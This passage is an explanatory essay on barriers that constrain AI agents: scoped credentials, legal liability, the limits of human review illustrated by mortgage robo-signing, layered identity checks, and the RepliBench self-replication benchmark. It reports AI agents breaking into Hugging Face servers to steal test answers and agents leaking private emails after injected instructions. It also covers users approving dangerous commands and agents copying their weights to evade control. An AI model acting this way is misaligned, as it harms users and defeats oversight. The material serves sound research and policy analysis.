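The most direct defence is a key that can't leave its device. It can't turn up in published code or a broker's database, so a thief needs the device itself or control of the computer attached to it. But the owner can't back it up, which makes recovery a problem again. A passkey that syncs between devices is easier to replace, but it is only as safe as the account that syncs it. Among organisations that reported technical obstacles to passkeys in the FIDO survey, 39% were concerned that people could export synced keys and 33% were concerned about recovery.

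Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a leaked secret. If a credential lasts an hour and leaks at a random moment, the thief has 30 minutes on average to use it, whereas most of the working keys that GitGuardian found in 2022 were still usable about four years later. But something has to renew the credential every hour, and if the program keeps a permanent renewal key in the same file, the thief can take both. The renewal key therefore belongs in protected hardware.

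Limiting a credential's permissions reduces the damage from misuse before it is cancelled. Instead of lending an agent the company's bank login, an owner could give it a separate credential that can only read invoices and pay existing suppliers up to $500 a day. If a thief takes it and the owner cancels it within three days, the company loses at most $1,500, and the owner's own login keeps working. Many organisations grant far more access than necessary. The Center for Internet Security reports that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained extra privileges involved no software vulnerability, and blames excessive permissions, bad settings and misused credentials. The Center publishes recommended settings, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. In Verizon's data on companies' outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took almost eight months to correct.

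For agents, the combination of permissions matters as well as the scope of each one. The programmer Simon Willison warns against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out, because a stranger's instructions in that text can then make the agent send out the data. An agent that reads strangers' emails is much safer, but less useful, if it can't send any.

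Requiring a touch on a hardware token prevents malicious software from using it overnight, but also prevents a legitimate agent from doing so. An owner can keep most of the security and most of the automation by letting the agent read statements and pay familiar suppliers without a touch, and requiring one before money goes to anyone new.

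## How legal responsibility works as a barrier

An accountability-based barrier establishes who will bear any resulting loss before an action goes through. A spending limit caps how much a company can lose through its agent, but it doesn't determine who bears that loss.

### From a signature to a claim

Imagine a city where a builder may put up a balcony only after a licensed engineer has signed the drawings. The barrier works in three steps:

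1. A rule names who must act or vouch for the action. Here it is a licensed engineer, and the building office turns away drawings that no engineer has signed.
2. Evidence ties the act to that person. The signature, the licence number and the office's records show who approved the drawings.
3. A penalty or a claim for damages follows if the approval was wrong. If the balcony falls, the people it injures can sue the engineer, and the licensing board can end the engineer's career.

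The clerk at the building office handles only the first two steps. They may not be able to tell a good calculation from a bad one, and rely on the engineer having a strong reason to get it right. A forged signature defeats the second step, no matter how good the rule is.

Requiring a signature on drawings deters careless approvals, gives injured people someone to claim compensation from, and makes one person look at the drawings before anyone builds. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the first two as the main goals of liability for harm caused by AI agents. The third is often the practical reason for requiring a signature.

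A signature can serve some of these purposes without serving others. If a well-insured engineer signs without reading, injured people can still claim compensation, but nobody has checked the work. A careful engineer with no money or insurance does check it, but can't compensate anyone who is hurt if the balcony still falls.

### Why better software does not get through

Software can do an engineer's calculations and put a signature on the drawings, but nobody can fine it, sue it or bar it from the profession. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A court could order a company to delete the program, but the company would bear that loss, and the injured people would get nothing from the deletion.

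Kolt lists the usual ways of disciplining a human agent, a person who acts on behalf of someone else (the principal). The principal can dismiss the agent. Authorities can impose a fine, withdraw a licence or seek a prison sentence, and other people can refuse to deal with the agent again. These sanctions depend on the agent caring about money, freedom or reputation, which AI agents don't do by default. Programming them to care could backfire, because an agent that protects its own money has a conflict of interest with its user, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off.

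Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem. They discourage disloyalty and laziness, but an AI agent often fails because it can't do the task. If software eventually made almost no mistakes, the case for requiring an engineer would weaken, and the city might reasonably drop the rule. But the barrier would fall when the city changed the rule, which could happen before the software was good enough or long after.

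Like an AI agent, a corporation has no body to imprison, yet corporations sign contracts and pay damages. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on giving AI agents money to lose, Pearson explains that the law can deter a corporation because people with a stake in it feel its losses and so try to keep it out of trouble. An AI agent usually has an owner who can be deterred in the same way, provided the owner can be found and has something to lose.

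### When the threat of liability deters

Suppose someone would gain *g* by cutting a corner. There is a probability *p* that this causes harm and a court makes them pay for it, and the bill would be *L*. The threat deters them if *pL* is greater than *g*. But nobody can pay more than they own, so if their assets are *A*, the condition becomes

*p* × min(*L*, *A*) > *g*.

Pearson credits the economist Steven Shavell with formalising this limit, called the judgment-proof problem. Pearson writes that telling a ten-year-old a mistake would cost $10 million might have no more effect than saying it would cost $10,000.

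In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to design balconies and can save $20,000 by skipping an engineer's check. Skipping the check creates a 2% chance of a collapse for which a court would order the company to pay $5 million. The table compares a solvent firm with a shell company whose owners have taken out nearly all its money.

| | Solvent firm | Empty shell company |
|---|---|---|
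| Assets when the claim arrives | $50 million | $10,000 |
| Most it can lose | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from skipping the check | $100,000 | $200 |
| Saving from skipping the check | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Does the threat deter it? | Yes | No |
| Payment to injured people after a collapse | $5 million | $10,000 |

Neither raising the damages to $50 million nor enforcing the law perfectly would deter the shell company, because it would still save $20,000 and could lose only $10,000. The threat of damages deters a company only if it has more than *g/p* to lose, which is $1 million here.

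Courts can sometimes hold the people behind a fraudulent company personally liable. Prison and professional bans also deter people who own nothing. This is a good reason to require a named engineer's signature as well as a company's, since an engineer who signs for a shell company with no assets can still lose their licence.

Even a solvent firm can become judgment-proof if its software repeats a mistake. Suppose the same fault in 1,000 balconies would lead to $5 billion in claims. The firm's $50 million would pay injured people one cent for each dollar they were owed. If the chance of such a fault is 2%, the expected harm is $100 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million on preventing the fault.

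The threat also fails if nobody can find the person responsible. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when there is no practical way to trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Somebody might release an agent deliberately, or die while it is still running. The operator might be in a country that ignores foreign courts. An agent might start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last one to the first one's owner. In these cases *p* is close to zero, so even a rich operator has little to fear.

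Most agents are not yet in that position. Pearson cites a contrasting incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had both made and used the agents, so it would have been the obvious company for Hugging Face to sue.

### Contracts that software can make alone

In the United States, a contract often doesn't need a human on either side. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. One state's version, West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. For example, a carmaker's computer can order parts when stock runs low, and a supplier's computer can accept the order, while everyone at both companies is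 asleep.

The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. A contract does not lose its validity just because software formed it, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (Justia). The Act defines an electronic signature as something that a "person", meaning an individual or an organisation such as a corporation, adopts with the intent to sign (GovInfo). A program can therefore apply the signature, but the signature must belong to a person in this sense.

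The state laws treat the program as its user's tool. If a company sets its computer to send purchase orders in the company's name, those orders bind the company as they would if an authorised employee had sent them. The model law's drafters considered programs that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

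The rules on mistakes also put most of the risk on whoever deploys the software. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a company's automated shop. The customer can cancel if the shop gave no chance to correct the error and the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. A company whose agent makes the same mistake can't use this rule and has to rely on its contract with the seller or on the general law of mistake.

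For ordinary buying and selling, then, the law lets software act alone as long as its owner accepts the consequences. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an entrepreneur who used AI for customer service and honoured the prices it had wrongly quoted. Wells Fargo's new contract applies the same principle by treating an agent's instructions as the customer's own. The banks that turned agents away were following their own policies, which they can change much faster than a legislature can change the law.

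### Decisions that a person has to make

Other rules require a particular human to do something, even if an owner is willing to pay for mistakes. The E-SIGN Act allows electronic notarisation, but the signature must come from "the person authorized to perform those acts". A document can be notarised without ink or a seal, but it still needs a notary, because part of the notary's job is to check who is signing. Many states now allow the notary to do this by video.

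The rules for company accounts are stricter. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, even if software drafted the whole report. The officer can't avoid the penalty by paying the company's creditors.

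Kolt notes that the EU AI Act requires human oversight in certain contexts. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. The rule is mainly meant to catch mistakes, since two people who check separately are less likely to make the same one.

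Requiring a human decision also limits volume. A company's software can make a million contracts overnight if the company is willing to be bound by them. But if each certificate needs ten minutes of a person's attention, that person can issue at most 48 in an eight-hour day, unless they stop reading what they sign.

### New rules on who answers for AI

Under a California law, AB 316, a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in October 2025 that the governor had signed the bill (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

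The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to use this defence. It has also come up outside California. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour what its customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

The Californian change is probably modest. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), a supporter says the bill only clarifies "what even the opposition agrees should be the law". The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis that state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), defendants can also dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether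 the harm was foreseeable and how much of the fault belongs to others.

In the deterrence formula, AB 316 raises *p* by removing one defense. It doesn't increase *A*, so an injured person may still win a case against a company with no money. It also doesn't settle how a developer and a user should divide the damages.

Baker Botts connects the California law to a 1979 IBM maxim that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. California accepts this reason but still allows computers to make decisions, and it makes the people and companies behind them answer for the results.

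The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Cheong and colleagues note that the directive also includes legal presumptions that help claimants when the manufacturer has most of the information. Both features matter for AI because outsiders would find it very hard to identify a careless decision in a model's training.

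The directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law, and the rules cover products that go on the market after that date. As of early December, they have therefore had no effect in court. The directive also leaves a large gap for agents that handle money, because it covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It would help someone whose AI-controlled heater started a fire, but not someone whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

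Other cases will test older law. Cheong and colleagues report several lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged young users to harm themselves or reinforced delusions. They also describe a New York bill that would prohibit chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue the provider, even if no licensed lawyer or doctor had signed anything.

### Does the law of agency fit software?

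Lawyers already have rules for people who act on behalf of others. In American agency law, an agent owes the principal loyalty and care, among other duties, and the agent's acts within its authority bind the principal. Researchers disagree about how much these rules help when the agent is a program.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, are optimistic. They use agency law as a list of problems to solve rather than proposing to apply it directly to software, and they argue that online commerce has solved many of these problems by other means. In their main example, an AI agent buys a $399 record player for its user. The shop's system has to accept the order and the bank has to approve the payment. The user can set an alert for any purchase over $250 and can dispute the charge afterwards.

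The optimistic case is strongest on identifying whom a seller is dealing with. A human agent who hides the existence of a principal becomes personally liable for the contract, so the seller always has somebody to sue. An AI agent can't be held liable this way, but Desai and Riedl point out that a shop's software can refuse any order that doesn't identify the principal and the limits of the agent's authority. The software can enforce this on every order, whereas human agents can lie or forget to disclose the principal.

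Cheong and colleagues think the legal mechanisms transfer badly to AI agents, because an agent has nothing to lose and because several parties shape its behaviour. One company trains the model, another runs it, a third builds the agent, and the user gives it instructions. Without internal records, an injured person may be unable to show which of them caused the harm. The same bad output could come from too little testing, a risk that a company knowingly took, or a reasonable compromise between two dangers.

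They also doubt that courts can simply treat the AI company as an employer. Employers must pay for harm that employees cause within the scope of their work, but usually not for harm they cause for private reasons. To tell the two apart, courts look for human failings such as drunkenness or a personal motive, and even these count differently from job to job. A program doesn't get drunk or act on a grudge, so this test is of little use in deciding which of its mistakes fall within the scope of its work.

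Applying agency law too literally could reward negligence. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that a principal's liability often depends on how much control the principal has. A company could then reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. But agency law also makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule for companies that design and deploy AI agents. Kolt would divide liability by considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

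The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want to hold responsible the people or companies who can change the software, and neither expects to discipline the software itself. Desai and Riedl's argument is convincing for their best examples, small purchases from established shops, because existing systems can identify the buyer and often reverse the payment. Cheong and colleagues are more persuasive about harm that nobody can reverse, such as a loss of privacy. They cite an experiment in which agents revealed 124 emails containing private data, including medical records and bank details, after a stranger claimed the request was urgent.

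Cheong and colleagues therefore want laws that assign duties to each company involved, as American law does for investment advisers and the firms that hold their clients' money. They also suggest strict liability for certain harms and a rule that makes defendants disprove fault when they control the evidence. These changes would strengthen the barrier by making it easier to hold someone liable, even if the software did not improve.

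### Bonds, insurance and legal status

None of this helps if the responsible company has no assets. A legislature could deal with that by requiring a bond, which is money a company sets aside in advance to pay claims. A bond large enough to change a company's behaviour can still be much too small to cover the harm. In the balcony example, a bond of a little over $1 million would deter the shell company from skipping the check, but paying injured people in full would take $5 million.

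Large bonds also keep out honest companies that don't have the cash. Pearson compares this with driving, where the law requires drivers to have insurance, not enough money to cover a five-car pile-up. An insurer covering the balconies would expect to pay $100,000 for each one built without a check. If the check prevents nearly all collapses and the insurer can verify that it was done, a company can save almost $100,000 on its premium by spending $20,000 on the check, so even the shell company has a reason to do it. If the insurer can't tell who checked, companies that check pay the same premium as those that don't, and the premium no longer gives them a reason to check.

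Pearson is mainly interested in agents that no longer have an owner. The essay explores, but doesn't recommend, the idea that such agents could hold money that a court could take. This would only work if the agent kept a stable identity, valued money and couldn't hide its assets from the court. Pearson also describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for an "Algorithmic Corporation". An authority would issue a digital certificate for the corporation, and whoever held the matching private key could act in its name. The corporation would own the assets, so nobody would need to decide where one AI system ends and another begins.

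The proposal still assumes an identifiable human owner, which an untethered agent doesn't have. It also relies on a secret key in place of a person. Several programs could share the key, or one program could use several corporations and abandon whichever got into trouble. Pearson calls this the incidence problem, because the penalty may not fall on whatever made the decision. An agent might also pay a person to open an account and take the blame, or rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer affect what it does.

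Money set aside to pay claims is useful even if it doesn't deter the agent. Pearson cites the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison with maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when the owner is bankrupt or unknown. Rajagopalan would also treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, so that any law-abiding company could refuse to serve it. Companies that rent out computing power could check registrations, since every agent has to run somewhere. Agents on private hardware or with stolen registrations would escape these checks, and the system would mostly burden agents that were willing to comply.

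Some proposals would give AI systems legal status of their own. The European Parliament discussed "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. In 2026, according to Pearson, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and take responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. Milei replied that if an agent values its survival or resources, it might fear bankruptcy or the loss of its assets. Legislators in several American states have instead introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI.

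Salib and Goldstein make a different argument for giving AI systems rights, including the right to own property. They argue that an AI system with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them would have a strong reason to act against humans, especially if it expected them to shut it down. Pearson worries that such rights would have the opposite effect, because the agents most eager for money would accumulate the most power.

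Giving an agent legal status without assets would leave injured people worse off than the present rules do. The agent would be a defendant with nothing to pay, much like an empty shell company, and the people behind it could say the agent was liable instead of paying themselves. A country that wanted to give agents legal status would need to require enough money or insurance before an agent could act, and to keep any human owners liable.

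## When the responsible person stops looking

An engineer who signs balcony drawings without reading them is still liable for them, but any mistake made by the software that produced them reaches the builder uncorrected. The building office can't tell, because the signature looks the same whether or not the engineer read the drawings. The barrier can therefore remain in law long after it has stopped catching mistakes. Outsiders may not find out until a balcony falls or a lawyer questions the engineer under oath.

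### How much one person can review

Suppose a person has to approve *n* items a day, a real review takes *t* minutes, and the person has *H* hours for it. They can review everything only if

*n* × *t* ≤ 60*H*.

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent drafts safety certificates, and an inspector spends ten minutes on each before signing. The company then buys a better agent that drafts ten times as many, but the inspector still works eight hours a day.

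| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates per day | 40 | 400 |
| Time needed at ten minutes each | 6 hours 40 minutes | 66 hours 40 minutes |
| Time available for each | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Share that can get a real review | 100% | 12% |
| Inspectors needed to review them all | 1 | 9 |

The inspector can review 48 certificates and sign the other 352 unread, glance at all 400, or refuse to sign more than 48. Of these, only refusing ensures that every signed certificate has been properly reviewed, but it wastes most of what the company paid for. Hiring eight more inspectors would also work, but the company would be paying nine people to check one agent's output.

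### Ten thousand documents a month

American mortgage companies got into this position without any AI. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. Instead of bringing a witness, it can usually submit an affidavit, a written statement sworn before a notary, in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. The judge can then decide the case from the documents. Foreclosures rose sharply after 2007, and the companies didn't hire enough people to check the documents.

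Jeffrey Stephan signed documents for GMAC Mortgage, one of the largest of these companies. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), sworn testimony for a Florida case, he estimated that his team brought him "a round number of 10,000" documents a month. Six months later, in the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) for a case in Maine, he put the recent figure at 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day. At 10,000 a month, someone who worked 21 eight-hour days and did nothing else would have one minute for each document, and Stephan also supervised a team of 14.

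He told the Maine lawyers that he compared the main figures in each affidavit with the company's computer system and looked at the borrower's name. He said he didn't read every paragraph, check whether the exhibits were attached, or appear before the notary. In Florida he had said he relied on his team's checks. The team didn't verify the information either, because it relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the documents. Those lawyers needed the affidavits as evidence, so each group could assume another had done the checking.

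Other companies did much the same. *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the US housing department's internal watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General, reports that some signers at Wells Fargo admitted signing as many as 600 documents a day. In a 2008 email, staff were asked to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They commonly had 100 affidavits to sign, which left 18 seconds for each. The bank gave some employees the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign, including one who had just come from jobs at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

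A mid-level manager at Wells Fargo tried to prove that her department was understaffed by having everyone, herself included, read and verify each affidavit before signing it. The trial was meant to last two weeks, but a backlog built up within days. She had in effect measured *t* and found that the department didn't have enough hours to check every affidavit. Senior managers then discovered the "unauthorized study" and ordered her to go back to signing without reading.

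### How the practice came out

Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, was defending the homeowner Nicolle Bradbury without pay when he came across several documents with Stephan's signature, according to the ABA Journal. He questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. Mother Jones (2010) reports that he then posted the transcript to a mailing list for consumer lawyers, and that a blog soon called Stephan the "New Robo Signer". By October, Ally (GMAC's renamed parent) and two other large companies had suspended foreclosures or evictions in the 23 jurisdictions. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010), the companies under suspicion handled $6.4 trillion in mortgages.

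The companies' own audits had not exposed the problem. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators reviewed 14 mortgage companies and found weak internal auditing at all of them. There had also been at least one public warning, in 2006, when a Florida court penalised GMAC for the same practice.

Most of the unread affidavits probably concerned real debts. The regulators examined about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on payments and the companies generally had the right to foreclose. Wrong fees were not widespread, and were too low as often as too high. But some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. A careful reader would have found nothing wrong most of the time, which makes this kind of reading easy to give up.

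The sworn figures were less reassuring in a smaller sample. HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) examined 36 affidavits from JPMorgan Chase. The bank could document the amount owed in only four, and three of those were inaccurate. Some of the evidence was missing because Chase's software had overwritten account histories.

### What it cost and what changed

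The early penalties were small. Stephan's affidavit against Bradbury left out an agreement that had changed her loan terms, an omission that someone checking the attachments might have noticed. The court dismissed the case and ordered Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought it, to pay legal fees and costs, according to Justia. Maine's highest court upheld that outcome without a finding of contempt. Dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, Justice Levy warned that the rule on signatures was "nothing more than a dead letter" if flagrant violations had no further consequences.

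The consequences were much larger in February 2012, when the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with five companies. More than $20 billion of that was relief for borrowers, such as reducing or refinancing their debts. The careless signatures had not removed the companies' liability, but the settlement came years after many of them, too late to stop the foreclosures that should not have happened.

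The settlement required signers to review the evidence personally, and companies to train them and record what each notary notarised. It also banned pay that rewarded haste. That ban made sense at Bank of America, where one notary described a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour. It wouldn't have changed much for Stephan, who testified that his pay didn't depend on volume, because he needed fewer documents or more colleagues who could sign them.

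### How often people approve what an agent asks

AI agents can put their users in Stephan's position several times an hour. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. About half of command-line users have also written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

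People can approve almost every request even when they check each one carefully. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

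Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six that it let through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the command did damage. The experiment therefore measured how attentive people are when they aren't liable, and people with something at stake may do better. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was promoting the automated checker as a replacement for manual approval.

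Anthropic took sessions from real projects that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the users who approved commands manually didn't stop every dangerous one, even with their own files at stake.

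In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated checker the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. This probably improves scrutiny for people who were clicking "approve" by reflex, but approval now depends on a program's skill instead of the attention of someone who is responsible for the result. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes systems.

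### Blame without control

The inspector with 72 seconds per certificate remains legally responsible for all 400. Elish (2019) names this position in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents with complex automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it.

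The mortgage signers partly fit the description. Stephan testified that he was following GMAC's procedures, but the blog's nickname referred to him, not the company. At Wells Fargo, signers told their managers that they couldn't handle the workload, and the managers responded by shortening the deadlines. However, the companies paid for the settlement.

A careless reviewer isn't always in a moral crumple zone. A reviewer who gets five certificates a day and is allowed to reject any of them has control, and deserves the blame for signing them unread. But if the reviewer gets 400 a day and isn't allowed to reject any, the person who set the workload made the important decision. Blaming the reviewer is then unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because the company can hire another signer and keep the same pace.

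### Does liability make people look?

A liable signer has good reasons to resist, and can slow down, buy insurance, or review a random sample of the work. Slowing down seems to have worked in New York, at least for a while. On 20 October 2010 the New York State Unified Court System (2010) ordered lenders' lawyers to sign a personal statement about the accuracy of each home foreclosure filing. The lawyers had to confirm that they had questioned the lender and carefully reviewed the papers, and they risked professional discipline if the filing was defective.

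Many lawyers hesitated to sign the affirmation. A law firm's alert to lenders, *Lack Of "Attorney Affirmation" Proves Fatal To Foreclosure* (2011), called them "understandably reluctant" and described a case that a court dismissed because the affirmation was missing. New foreclosure cases dropped to 16,655 in 2011, which the courts attributed "in large part" to the new rules, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *Courts see foreclosure filings rise even with new stringent requirements* (2014). Unlike Stephan, these lawyers risked their own licences and could refuse to file.

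Part of the slowdown was just delay. Lenders had suspended many foreclosures themselves, and NYRL (2014), a coalition that campaigns for fair lending in New York, complained of a "shadow docket" of cases that lenders had started and then let stall. New cases climbed back to an estimated 44,469 in 2014. We can't tell from the number of cases whether the lawyers had by then caught up with the checking or got used to signing.

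Liability also gives a signer a reason to review a certificate only if the review costs less than the loss it prevents. Suppose the inspector's time costs $60 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $10, and an undetected error costs the company $5,000. If one certificate in 100 is wrong, a review prevents an average loss of $50. If a better agent reduces the error rate to one in 1,000, the average loss prevented falls to $5, and the company has a financial reason to stop reviewing even if the inspector's workload stays the same.

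Stopping may be sensible if the company bears the whole loss. But suppose each error also costs a stranger $50,000 that the company never has to pay. Each review then costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $55, but only $5 of that loss would fall on the company. Insurance doesn't change this, because it covers only what the company owes.

Sampling makes better use of limited time. Suppose eight of the 400 certificates are wrong each day, and the inspector picks 40 at random and reviews each one properly. The chance of finding at least one bad certificate is about 57% on the first day and 99% within five days, but nine out of ten bad certificates still get through. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a fault that an agent keeps repeating, provided the inspector can halt the whole batch, but it is unlikely to catch a single mistake that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a thief.

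### What a real review needs

People push back more when an agent asks them about fewer, larger things. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but even these show that users looked at the plans. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets the agent write code without asking him, but goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams.

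A company can do the same with the inspector's 400 certificates by having software send the 40 riskiest to the inspector and approve the rest. This restores the ten minutes, but the other 360 then depend entirely on how well the software recognises risk. The company should at least admit that nobody reviews those 360, instead of collecting a signature on each. A fixed limit on signatures per person per day would help ensure that people actually review the certificates they still sign.

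Time to review is not enough unless the reviewer also has the authority to hold up the work and a manager who won't punish them for the backlog. The manager at Wells Fargo made time for a real review but lost that time as soon as the review delayed the work. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about how the bank notarised documents and that managers told them to carry on, although one of the managers didn't recall this.

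Someone also has to check the reviewers. An employer could do this by occasionally slipping a known error into the queue, as in Anthropic's experiment, with a safeguard so that it can't do any harm. The share of these errors that reviewers catch measures their scrutiny directly, and if it falls after the fiftieth item of the day, the employer knows to cap the daily queue at about fifty. Asking reviewers whether they read everything is not enough, since the mortgage signers swore that they had personal knowledge of facts they had never checked.

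## Gates that combine all three

Most gates use checks of more than one kind. Someone opening a bank account online may have to solve a puzzle, type in a code from a text message, photograph a passport and agree to the bank's terms. How well such a gate stops a machine depends on whether a visitor must pass all the checks or can choose among them.

### Adding up layers and routes

If a visitor has to pass every check, the cost of getting through is the sum of the costs of defeating each one. In an invented example, an online marketplace asks new sellers to solve a puzzle, confirm a phone number and prove their identity. Defeating these checks costs a fraudster 2 cents, $1 and $200, for a total of $201.02. The identity check provides nearly all the protection. If software made the puzzle free to solve, the fraudster's total cost would fall by only 2 cents.

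Now suppose fraudsters can also buy an established seller's account for $40. As with an account that has several ways in, only the cheapest route counts, so getting past the gate costs $40. In general, it costs

*C* = min over routes *r* of (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ),

where the sum covers the checks on route *r*. When a visitor must pass every check, the hardest one matters most. When there are alternative routes, the easiest route does.

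This makes erosion hard to notice. The cost of defeating the identity check could fall from $200 to $39 without making the gate any cheaper to pass, because buying an existing account would still be the cheapest route. If it fell to $10, opening a new account would cost $11.02, and fraudsters would switch. A marketplace that judged the check by its fraud losses would see no change until the cost of defeating the check had fallen by about four-fifths.

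Several mediocre checks can also combine into a good one. A machine that passes each of five independent checks 70% of the time passes all five only about 17% of the time. But honest visitors fail checks too, so adding checks also turns more of them away. United Nations University's *captchas losing ground to ai* cites Baymard Institute studies which found that 8.66% of first attempts at text CAPTCHAs failed, rising to nearly 30% when the CAPTCHA was case-sensitive. Three independent checks that each rejected 8.66% of honest visitors would turn away about 24% of them, unless the website allowed retries.

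### What a know-your-customer check tests

A bank runs a KYC check to find out who is answerable for an account, but it can only test this indirectly. In a typical online check, the applicant enters a name, address, date of birth and identity number, photographs a passport or driving licence, and then takes a live picture or short video of their face. Software compares the face with the document, and the bank checks the details against other records.

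The typed details work like a weak password, because employers, landlords and data thieves may also have them. The photographs, like other face checks, are a capability-gap barrier, because a program that could fake a convincing document and a matching face would pass.

Better image software can therefore erode the check, but the law still requires the bank to identify its customers, and a regulator can still fine it for failing to. A faked photograph breaks the link between the account and the person who opened it, as the forged signature in the balcony example broke the link between the drawings and the engineer. The name on the account may belong to nobody, or to someone whose passport details leaked. Fraud victims can complain to the bank, but they have little chance of finding the thief.

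Asking for two photographs adds less protection than it seems to. If a machine passes each comparison 10% of the time and the results are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. But if the same image tool produces the document and the face, a machine that passes one comparison will often pass the other, so it could pass both close to 10% of the time.

A bank can replace part of the check with one based on a secret. Many passports contain a chip whose data the issuing government has signed with its private key. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, which nobody can forge just by being good at faking images. The signature shows that the data came from the government, but not that the person holding the passport is its owner, so the bank still has to compare faces or ask the applicant to visit a branch.

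Even a perfect identity check can't keep out software if a real person is willing to pass the check for it. Criminals pay people, known as money mules, to open accounts under the mules' own names. The documents are real, the face matches and a person is legally answerable, although that person may have nothing to lose. An honest owner's agent doesn't have to defeat the check either, because the owner has already passed it. KYC therefore stops only software that has no person behind it.

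### RepliBench

Researchers have tested AI agents on such checks to find out whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without permission. To do so, the model would probably have to pay for computing power, and some sellers want to know who their customers are. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench* to measure the skills involved. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover getting money and computing power, taking a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the copy and keeping it running.

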